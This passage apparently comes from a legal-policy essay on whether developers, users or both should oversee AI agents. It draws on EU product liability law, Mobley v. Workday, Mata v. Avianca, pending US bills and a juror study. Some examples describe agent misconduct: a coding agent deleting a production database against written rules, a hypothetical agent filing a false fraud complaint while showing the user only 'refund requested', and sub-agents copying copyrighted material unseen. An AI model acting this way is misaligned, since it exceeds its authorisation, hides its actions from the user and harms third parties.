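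Manufacturers can still avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. If a product is still under the manufacturer's control, however, that time includes the whole period of control. A developer therefore has a financial reason to keep up with what researchers and customers learn about its model.

The directive creates liability for a missing update but no duty to supply one. For security updates, that duty comes from a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, as Prighter's *Recital 31* explains.

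Victims also get help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence it holds, which could include interaction logs, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. This resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, except that the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption.

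If a careless deployer contributed to the accident, the developer still owes an injured outsider the full amount. The developer can then try to recover a share from the deployer or from other manufacturers in the chain under national law.

The directive covers only certain losses to individuals. The table assumes that a defective agent caused each one.

| Harm | Compensation under the directive |
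|---|---|
| An agent that runs a heating system causes a fire and burns a tenant | Yes |
| A personal agent erases someone's family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| A coding agent erases a company's database | No, because the data were for professional use |
| A shopping agent overspends | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An email agent sends a private file to a stranger | Not for the breach of privacy itself |
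| A recruitment agent discriminates against older applicants | Not for the discrimination itself |

Many of the mistakes that office agents make are in the lower half of this table. For these, victims would have to rely on national law, contracts or other EU rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for such a law and discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

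### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law may offer another way to hold the supplier of an AI tool liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, defines an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Mobley argued that Workday, the company rather than its software, was such an agent because employers had handed part of their hiring to it. He wanted to hold the agent itself liable, which reverses respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes a principal liable for its agent's acts.

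In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those alleging that the software had a worse effect on protected groups. As Mobley described it, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". By contrast, Lin said, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty would not be the employer's agent. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true, so she ruled that a supplier can be liable but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

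The case is still unresolved. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces it through March 2026. In May 2025 Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, and Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she expanded the action to include features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and Workday asked for permission to appeal early. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, within the next few years.

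Workday's best argument is that an agent must act subject to its principal's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's software scores applicants. Chang replies that an employer can still reconfigure or turn off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Having the right to do these things is enough for control, even if the employer never uses it. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion", because the employer keeps the formal right of control while the supplier makes the moment-to-moment decisions. Chang says the term is a new label for an existing principle.

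Chang would decide whether a software supplier is the employer's agent by how much of the hiring decision the employer has handed over. A supplier whose software rejects people before any human sees their applications is an agent, while one that provides a searchable list of candidates is not. When software only makes recommendations, the answer depends on whether recruiters consider each one or approve almost all of them. Chang contrasts Mobley with Walters v. OpenAI, in which a journalist asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about ninety minutes that the answer was false. OpenAI won, and on Chang's analysis the journalist still made the decision.

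As support, Chang says that three independent drafters have arrived at the same idea: Lin, Mobley's lawyers, and the California regulators who adopted a similar definition of "agent" in 2025. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because Mobley's lawyers have a side to argue and the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling, which Chang says the text closely tracks. But the California rule matters in its own right because it is already binding there.

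The case offers less support for a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Workday sold software made for screening job applicants and contracted directly with employers. The developer of an underlying model may have no contract with the employer and may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring, so by analogy the case applies better to Cursor than to Anthropic. Mobley's argument also depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not help the victim of a deleted database.

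### Models that customers download

A developer that lets customers download a model loses most of its power to oversee that model. The developer cannot see what the model does on someone else's computer or shut it down there. It can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Customers can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

The two legal routes to holding a developer responsible are weaker when it only publishes a model for others to download. Chang thinks such a company is not the agent of an employer that downloads the model, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects, not the original author. But a company that gives a model away to attract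 paying customers may still be acting commercially. It is also unclear whether a developer keeps control of a downloaded model merely because it can publish a new version.

Negligence applies more easily, since Ramakrishnan would let courts examine the decision to release the model. The developer's duty would then consist mainly of work before release, such as testing what the model can do with its safeguards removed or giving a small group early access. If the duty ended when someone downloaded the model, a company could escape it by giving up control, and the most careless developers would have the most reason to do so.

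Some deployers have good reasons to want models they can run on their own computers. A hospital with such a model does not have to send patients' records to the developer. The hospital can also retrain the model, so it should take over some of the duty to correct it. Few small firms have the staff for this work.

### The risk of deterring useful releases

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes the economic case against broad liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. American software companies have mostly been able to disclaim liability in their contracts. Ball believes this helped software drive two decades of growth, and that exposing it to tort claims could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt". He also cites other technologies that have had legal protection, including Covid vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches. These examples show that industries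 can innovate with legal protection, but not that they need it, since cars have improved a great deal under product liability.

A better version of the argument concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for. Suppose that each year a model that finds security flaws would save the public $50 million, earn its developer $3 million, and help criminals cause $5 million of harm even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would leave society $48 million a year better off. Under strict liability for misuse, the developer would lose $2 million a year, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would owe nothing and would release the model, but the victims would bear the $5 million. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can take such benefits into account.

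Besides the AI LEAD Act, Congress has proposals of both kinds. Stanciuc describes a bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A draft by Representative Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In the example above, a developer with proper safeguards could release its model under the first approach but would lose money under the second.

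Chang answers the economic objection by pointing to staffing agencies and recruiters, which have faced liability as agents for decades and survived. Suppliers can also share the cost with customers by contract. This reply is fair for companies like Workday, which choose their customers and know what they are selling, but less convincing for a general-purpose model with millions of unknown users.

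Ball does not think users should bear every loss. He asks why a small business should pay if an attacker hijacks its agent and a stranger loses money. One of his compromises would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed recognised safety practices. This would help oversight because developers would know what to do before an accident. Its value would depend on how quickly the standards kept up with the models.

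Ball is more attracted to a system in which AI programs negotiate a contract for each commercial use, and the developer accepts more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would get protection from tort claims. One reader objected that an injured stranger has not signed any contract. Ball would have the contracts compensate outsiders, but the outsiders would have no say in the amount. Contracts therefore seem a poor substitute for a victim's right to sue, even if a good way to divide losses between a developer and a large customer.

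### Applying the duty to PocketOS

A duty on the developer would have required Anthropic to investigate once it learned of the deletion. It could have tested whether the model also gave destructive commands based on guesses in other settings, and retrained it if so. Every company using the model would have benefited, including those with stray tokens that no one had found yet.

None of the legal routes would clearly have made Anthropic pay. The EU directive had not yet begun to apply, and it excludes professional data anyway. Mobley's argument depends on a discrimination statute. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, a court might well call the deletion a malfunction, because the model ignored written rules it should have followed. But the car-rental firms lost only money, and a human engineer who wiped the wrong volume by mistake would usually be careless rather than criminal, so the firms would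 have to persuade a court to base the duty on expectations of safety instead.

Even a very good developer could not have prevented all the damage. If retraining reduced such mistakes to one in a million tasks, and customers gave the model 10 million tasks a year, about ten serious mistakes would still happen each year. The agent's access and the customer's backups, which Anthropic does not control, would determine whether the customer lost a few test files or an entire database.

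Sometimes an agent causes harm even though the model makes no mistake. Suppose a firm gives an agent full access to its live customer database and tells it to delete inactive accounts. The firm's records wrongly list 4,000 active customers as inactive, so the agent deletes their accounts. Retraining the model would not help, and the developer could not have known that the records were wrong. Ramakrishnan's rule against careless entrustment would apply only if the developer had reason to distrust the firm.

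If the developer alone had the oversight duty, nobody would be obliged to prevent this loss. The firm could have limited the agent's access, checked a sample of the accounts or kept a backup, but it would have no duty to do so.

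## The case for putting the duty on the user

One argument for putting the oversight duty on users is that they often know something about the task that nobody else does. For example, an employee who tells an agent to delete inactive accounts may well know that the firm's records are unreliable.

### Why the user

The user sets the goal, so they are best placed to judge whether the agent has understood it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. A developer reading the log would see nothing wrong, since plenty of people want expensive rooms. The user would recognise the mistake at once and could have prevented it by stating a price limit.

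Consumers also usually decide which accounts to connect to an agent. Someone who wants help with email doesn't have to give the agent access to a bank account. And when a person uses an agent at home, they may be the only one present to stop it.

Another argument is that people delegate less carefully if someone else always pays for the mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a travel agent program has a 2 percent chance of making an unwanted $500 booking. Setting a price limit and reading the confirmation page takes the user a few minutes, worth $2, and cuts the chance to 0.2 percent. The expected loss falls from $10 to $1, so the effort is worthwhile. But if the supplier refunds every unwanted booking, the user saves $2 worth of time by skipping these precautions. The supplier then raises its prices to cover the refunds, so careful users pay more because others were careless.

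*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a businessman who used AI tools for much of his company's work, including customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more errors. He may have done this partly to protect his reputation, but the incentive argument predicts the same behaviour.

The argument justifies making users bear some, but not all, of the loss. American law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50, and most people still look after their cards. It is unclear whether that cap would apply to the hotel booking, because the user authorised the agent but not that price. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the existing payment rules offer only a partial analogy.

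### What suppliers' terms require

Suppliers already assign much of the oversight to their customers. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. The *Service terms* similarly require anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT and connects it to an outside service to ensure that the connection complies with OpenAI's rules for app developers.

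OpenAI's terms for its autonomous agents, called Dots, go further. Users must give their Dots clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what they do, and are liable for the transactions the Dots make for them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the change to 30 September 2026.

Other suppliers take a similar position. Loyal Agents, a project on consumer AI agents, surveyed the terms of four products, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and concluded that all four implicitly put the risk on the user and that paying for a subscription made no real difference. In a disclaimer quoted by ConductAtlas, the grocery-delivery company Instacart warns customers that its tools may "act inconsistently with your intent" and says that it is not responsible.

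Suppliers describe the same arrangement as a benefit. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told users "You're always in control", according to The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. The company said the agent would ask permission before doing anything of consequence and that users could interrupt it at any point.

The product has controls that support this claim. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists a stop control, a visible record of the agent's actions, required approval for tasks such as paying for a shopping cart, and a "watch mode" in which the user has to supervise sensitive tasks. But the agent can ask for feedback and, in some cases, carry on if the user doesn't reply. An absent user may therefore stop some actions by not answering, but not others.

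These controls are a better reason for a duty to monitor than the contract terms are. But people buy an agent so they can do something else while it works, and the duty conflicts with that. A user who has to watch every step may save little time.

### Consumers, employees and professionals

How much a user can fairly be asked to do depends on what kind of user it is.

| | Consumer | Deployer's employee | Professional |
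|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What they want, but often little about the subject | The employer's business and procedures | The subject, and what counts as competent work |
| Control | The instruction, the connected accounts and any limits the product offers | Often only the instruction, because the employer sets the permissions | The instruction, and whether to rely on the result |
| Who pays for careless supervision | The consumer, who may have little money | Usually the employer | The professional or their firm, often through insurance |
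| A duty they could carry out | Set limits, read confirmations and stop obvious mistakes | Follow the firm's rules, stop the agent when something looks wrong and report it | Check the result before anyone relies on it |

When the user is an employee, a duty on the user mostly becomes a duty on the deployer. If an office worker carelessly lets an agent send out private files, the employer is liable under the ordinary rule of respondeat superior, because a human employee has committed the wrong. This applies only if the employee could have noticed the problem. If the firm gave one clerk twenty agents to watch, the firm itself would be at fault.

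The case for putting the duty on the user is strongest for professionals, because they are trained to judge the agent's work and their clients already pay them for that judgement.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata brought a personal injury suit against the airline Avianca. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the case with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking them. Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it said yes. When nobody else could find the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which also came from ChatGPT.

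In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He found bad faith partly because the lawyers had stood by the false opinions after the court questioned whether they were real.

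The facts suit a user's duty unusually well. A lawyer can look up a decision in minutes, without knowing how the model works, and before anyone relies on the brief. But Castel was applying a rule about what lawyers sign, and OpenAI was not a party, so the case doesn't settle whether a supplier should share the blame. The fine also didn't solve the wider problem, since the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database lists hundreds of later cases involving invented material. A model that invented fewer cases would protect every lawyer's clients, not just those whose lawyers check its output.

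### The warned doctor and the RISE Act

In most US states, the maker of a prescription drug can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of each patient. Lawyers call the doctor a "learned intermediary". The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks, and the patient normally can't get the drug without a prescription.

The rule protects the manufacturer only if its warning was adequate. A company that played down a side effect can still be liable to the patient. A company that sold a contaminated batch can also be liable, regardless of what it told the doctor.

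Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed something similar for AI in June 2025, in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect a developer from civil claims over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the specification that guides its behaviour, tell professionals about its known limits and failures, and keep this information current. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The bill did not get past committee in 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

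The disclosure requirement is the best part of the bill, because professionals can check an agent more effectively when they know where it tends to fail. But the drug rule mainly governs warnings, while the RISE Act would also protect a developer that had disclosed a fault it could easily have fixed. Drug companies must also satisfy a regulator before selling a drug, and a doctor can expect next month's pills to have the same ingredients as this month's. An AI developer, by contrast, would write its own description of its model and might soon change the model.

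The bill also assumes that the professional can catch the error. A lawyer can look up a citation, but a radiologist may have to read the whole scan again to find out whether the AI tool missed a tumour. Radiologists who did this every time would save little work, and those who didn't would be liable for errors that they had no practical way to find.

### Explaining plans and actions

Desai and Riedl want agents to explain their plans so that users can prevent mistakes, and to give explanations after acting so that users can understand mistakes and perhaps reverse them.

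In their main example, someone asks an agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with some beach time and some "cool experiences". Within an hour the agent has booked and paid for the whole trip. Under their proposal, the agent might first show the dates, the total price and any non-refundable bookings. A user who gets seasick could then remove the diving trip before paying for it. Afterwards, the user could check a record of each booking and the reason for it, and cancel any unwanted ones while cancellation was still free.

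This design works well for holidays, because the user understands the choices and has time to wait. It would have been less useful to PocketOS. A plan at the start of that job would have described routine work in the staging environment, because the agent chose to delete the volume only after it ran into a credential problem. The agent could have helped only by explaining the deletion just before carrying it out, then waiting for an answer. Someone would also have to decide which commands needed an explanation, to avoid alert fatigue.

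The explanation also comes from the system that the user is supposed to be checking. The PocketOS agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, so it might have told the user that. Besides explanations, Desai and Riedl want two things that users cannot provide themselves: limits in the interfaces through which agents reach other software, and models trained to respect duties such as loyalty.

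### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

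One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators did make mistakes, but they were relying on a display that concealed the fault.

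Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, see the same danger in a 2018 accident in Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, since she was responsible for watching the road and federal investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone. But the investigators also criticised Uber, which had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Uber was responsible for relying so heavily on one person.

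Elish's argument is therefore compatible with blaming a careless user. Schwartz had weeks to look up his cases and an obvious way to do it. A user with a few seconds and a misleading display lacks both the time and an obvious way to check, and a rule that treats both users alike gives the developer less reason to improve the display.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to tell such cases apart. A court would examine how the AI system pursued its goal, what consequences it could predict and what safeguards it had. The court would treat these findings as evidence about the people behind the system, then work out how the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone who had retrained the model each contributed to the harm.

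Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user sees a report and has no obvious reason to suspect how the agent produced it. They argue that the agent's autonomy can shield the user, the deployer and the developer, because none of them clearly intended or foresaw the copying.

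Under this approach, the user's failure to intervene would not excuse a developer whose design hid the copying. The missing alert would be evidence that the developer was careless. Evidence that the user read a clear warning and clicked past it could protect the developer. The approach is a sensible way to divide blame after an accident, but it depends on good logs, and a user still has to know beforehand what to watch for.

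### The German ruling against Google

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-generated search summaries. Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that the court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

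The ruling concerns text rather than actions, and Schneier writes as though it might be overturned. Google both developed and deployed the AI, so the court did not have to choose between the two roles. But the defence the court rejected closely resembles the clauses that make customers responsible for checking outputs.

Schneier also describes an Ontario lawsuit that shows a deeper weakness in the defence. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because one of its summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender. A reader who checks the claim will not be misled, but MacIsaac is protected only if every reader checks, and he cannot make them do so.

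Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. But even a small fraction of that would be far more than readers could be expected to catch.

### Duties that a provider could not waive

Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which his office released in June 2026, would limit how far the supplier of a consumer agent could pass its duties to the user. It covers agents that people authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers.

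Under the draft, an agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure its agents comply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, would register providers and could remove those that broke the rules.

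The draft bars providers from waiving or limiting these duties by contract, by terms of service "or by any form of user consent". The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) summarises the ban as covering "any mechanism". Terms that conflict with the duties would not count in deciding what a user could reasonably expect. A provider could probably still ask its users to monitor their agents, but it could not use that request to escape its own duty of care.

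Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced version still describes the duties as non-waivable. The official record, U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists the bill at 25 pages, the same length as the draft. Like the RISE Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

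The draft counts people who run their own agents as providers, so someone who set up an agent at home would have to register with the FTC before connecting it to a large platform. This is odd, though it makes some sense because that person controls the agent's settings as well as its task. But few hobbyists could do the testing and record-keeping that the draft would require of a company.

The duties also protect only the user. Under the draft, a working group of federal agencies would develop proposals to address harm to businesses from an agent's fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the introduced bill also has no rule for dividing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent does something its user did not authorise.

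### Harm to strangers

Suppose a retired man with $3,000 in savings asks an agent to get a refund for a faulty kettle. The agent decides that a fraud complaint will work faster than a polite request, and it files one with the shop's payment company. The man's screen shows only "refund requested". The payment company freezes the shop's account for two weeks, and the shop loses $40,000 in sales.

The user set the goal and connected the account, but he never asked for a false complaint and had no sign that the agent had made one. A court might well find that he had not been careless, and then the shop would get nothing from him under negligence law. If he were strictly liable, the shop could still collect only a small part of its loss, and he would lose his savings over something he could not have prevented. Compulsory insurance would pay the shop but would not help him see the complaint.

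The supplier could have shown the user the complaint before the agent sent it, or trained the agent not to make accusations without evidence. If the user alone had the oversight duty, the supplier would not have to do either.

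## The case for sharing the duty

Sharing the duty of oversight between the retired man and his agent's supplier could have protected the shop. Under some proposals, every party is responsible for the whole loss. Under others, each party has its own tasks, or responsibility is divided according to how independently the agent works.

### Treating the parties as one enterprise

In 2014 the legal scholar David Vladeck imagined a driverless car instructed to avoid hitting people at all costs. When a woman darts into the road, the car could swerve into a brick wall with little danger to its passengers. Instead it brakes gently and hits her, and nobody can find a defect that explains why.

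Vladeck thought product liability could deal with most accidents, because courts can infer a defect when a product keeps failing in the same way. The woman's accident fits no such pattern. For cases like hers, he proposed that the companies that designed, programmed and built the car share strict liability as a "common enterprise". American regulators already use that doctrine against groups of related companies that defraud consumers, looking at whether the companies share managers, offices or money. Vladeck would loosen it considerably, requiring only that the companies had worked towards the same product. They would be liable even if none of them had done anything wrong, so a court would in effect make them insure the victim.

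*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) extends the idea to AI that helps diagnose patients. It proposes treating the physician, the hospital and the system's manufacturer as one enterprise and holding them strictly liable. These three parties are roughly the user, the deployer and the developer, whereas Vladeck's enterprise included only the companies that made the car.

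Patients would benefit mainly because they would not have to prove whose mistake it was, which can be very difficult. The article cites a lawsuit over the da Vinci surgical robot in which the trial court refused to hear a physician with experience of robotic surgery, because the physician lacked technical knowledge of that system. A hospital and a manufacturer have better access to the records, and they can argue about their shares after the patient has been paid.

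Including the physician is harder to justify, because strict liability would cover errors that a doctor has no practical way to find, such as the radiologist's missed tumour. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* explains that a clinician who doesn't know how an AI system reached its answer can treat the system as a knowledgeable colleague or largely ignore it.

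The common-enterprise article also argues that shared strict liability would give everyone a strong incentive to take care. That depends on how the parties divide the damages. Suppose a diagnostic system has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million injury, and the manufacturer could remove the risk for $70,000 a year. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $100,000 a year. But if the three parties always split the damages equally, the precaution saves the manufacturer only about $33,000 a year, so the manufacturer will not pay for it alone. The hospital could offer to contribute, since it already has a contract with the manufacturer. A developer and a user who have never dealt with each other are much less likely to make such an agreement.

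Vladeck avoids most of this problem by limiting his rule to accidents that nobody can explain. Crane and Railway could trace the PocketOS deletion to a particular token and command, so the rule would not cover it. A court could instead ask what each company should have done and set the shares accordingly.

### When one party cannot pay

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from one party, but it normally applies to parties that a court has already found liable. It matters most when one of them has no money.

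Suppose an agent causes a loss of $1,000,000. A court puts 15 percent of the fault on the developer, 60 percent on the deployer and 25 percent on the user, and the deployer is insolvent.

| | Share of fault | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 15% | $150,000 | $375,000 |
| Deployer (insolvent) | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| User | 25% | $250,000 | $625,000 |
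| Victim recovers | | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the last column, the developer and the user must cover the deployer's missing $600,000. Their own shares are in the ratio of 3 to 5, so the developer pays another $225,000 and the user another $375,000. American law usually splits a missing share in proportion to fault in this way, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how jurors assign blame for harm involving AI. In Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman (1983), for example, a California court raised shares of 10 and 40 percent to 20 and 80 percent because another party was insolvent.

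These figures assume that the user can pay. If the user is a consumer with $20,000, the developer pays $980,000 for 15 percent of the fault. That seems harsh, but otherwise a victim who did nothing wrong would bear the deployer's share. The rule also gives the developer a reason to care whether its customers are insured. A developer might respond by refusing to sell to small firms, which would be a real drawback.

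Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault passes a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 percent. In the example, only the deployer passes the threshold, and it has no money, so the victim would again recover only $400,000.

Where the law makes a defendant liable for the whole loss once its share of the fault passes a threshold, a great deal can depend on who takes on an AI agent's share. In Spencer v. Johnson (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two together because the employer was vicariously liable, and the total of 64 percent passed the state's 60 percent threshold, making the employer liable for the whole loss. If the employee had been an AI agent, the jury could not have given it a share, and the 19 percent might have gone to someone other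 than the employer, leaving the employer below the threshold.

### Where jurors put the agent's blame

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment to see where that blame would go. They recruited 199 American adults online and asked each to act as a juror in two of four invented cases. In the case closest to PocketOS, an AI system deleted important business data without checking with anyone. The victim managed the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. The other cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

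The participants divided the fault in three rounds. In the first, they divided it among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how the law bases payments on fault, and a calculator showed what each party might have to pay.

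About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. They blamed it in 97 of the 389 usable allocations, more often in the data-loss case (37 percent) than in the weight-loss case (10 percent).

One participant first assigned 40 percent of the fault to the deployer, 35 percent to the user, 15 percent to the AI system and 10 percent to the victim. When the AI system was no longer an option, the same participant assigned 30 percent to the deployer, 45 percent to the user and 25 percent to the victim. The deployer's share fell because the participant could no longer blame its product.

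Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. On the assumption that the deployer should take on all of the AI system's blame, some of it leaked to the victim or the user in 73 percent of the allocations that had blamed the system. But that figure includes jurors who only scaled up everyone's share. After allowing for scaling, the researchers still found leakage in 27 percent. The lower figure is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on that assumption about the deployer.

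When fault shifts to the user, the victim loses out if the user cannot pay. Joint and several liability would fix that, but it would not help when fault shifts to the victim, because that reduces the award itself. In the data-loss case, participants put an average of 41 percent of the fault on the victim once they could no longer blame the AI system. PocketOS would face a similar risk if it sued its suppliers, because of where it kept its backups.

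The last round tested what the researchers call liability cliffs, where a small change in fault causes a large change in what someone owes or recovers. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. A common modified version sets the cliff at 50 percent. Joint and several liability creates a cliff for defendants, since a defendant with any fault can owe the whole loss. The fourth rule in the experiment had the same effect once the deployer's share reached 51 percent.

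Participants rarely changed their allocations to help the victim, even when they knew about a cliff that might have given them a reason to. They crossed the cliff in 10 of the 258 allocations they made after learning about one, and nine of those changes helped the victim. In the comparison group, which learned only rules without cliffs, 3 of 131 allocations crossed the same lines. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the four rules raised the chance of a finding on the victim's side of the line by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

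The people whose fault percentages crossed a payment threshold did not mention the money when they explained their answers. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent while giving almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 percent after assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe, though the case did not mention such a promise.

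Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures should apply joint and several liability to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for pollution, though they generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share. The experiment is fairly good evidence that jurors would not invent fault to make a rich company pay. Participants gave the deployer no fault in 58 of the 68 relevant allocations before learning about the rule, and they changed only two of those afterward. But all of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments. The experiment also treated the developer and the deployer as one party, so it cannot show how jurors would divide blame between Anthropic and Cursor.

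### Separate tasks for each party

Joint liability gets victims compensated, but it doesn't specify a company's day-to-day duties. Legislators can specify those duties by assigning each party the tasks that suit its access to the agent.

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 25 passes the provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. These rules were due to apply from August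 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

Colorado's SB 189, signed in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law, covers decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Under the final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must explain its system's limits and how to monitor it, and must tell deployers about important updates. A deployer must offer a person who has been turned down a review by a trained human, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must not simply default to the software's answer.

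The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is mainly about liability. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. BillTrack50 (2025) lists its referral to the Judiciary Committee that month as the last action, and the bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

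| | EU AI Act | Colorado's SB 189 | AI LEAD Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk systems | Important decisions about people | AI systems as products |
| Developer (the Act's "provider") | Build in ways to oversee and stop the system; supply instructions | Disclose uses, limits and updates; explain monitoring; keep records for three years | Take care over design and warnings; pay for dangerous defects even after taking care |
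| Deployer | Assign trained overseers; monitor; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Notify people; explain adverse decisions within 30 days; offer human review; keep records for three years | Avoid substantially modifying the product or intentionally misusing it |
| Who pays the victim | Left to other laws | Developer and deployer, by relative fault, in discrimination cases | Mostly the developer; the deployer if the developer is insolvent or out of reach |

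Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, calls it the first government framework specifically about agents. Such guidance can influence what courts regard as reasonable care, but it does not itself give a victim a legal claim.

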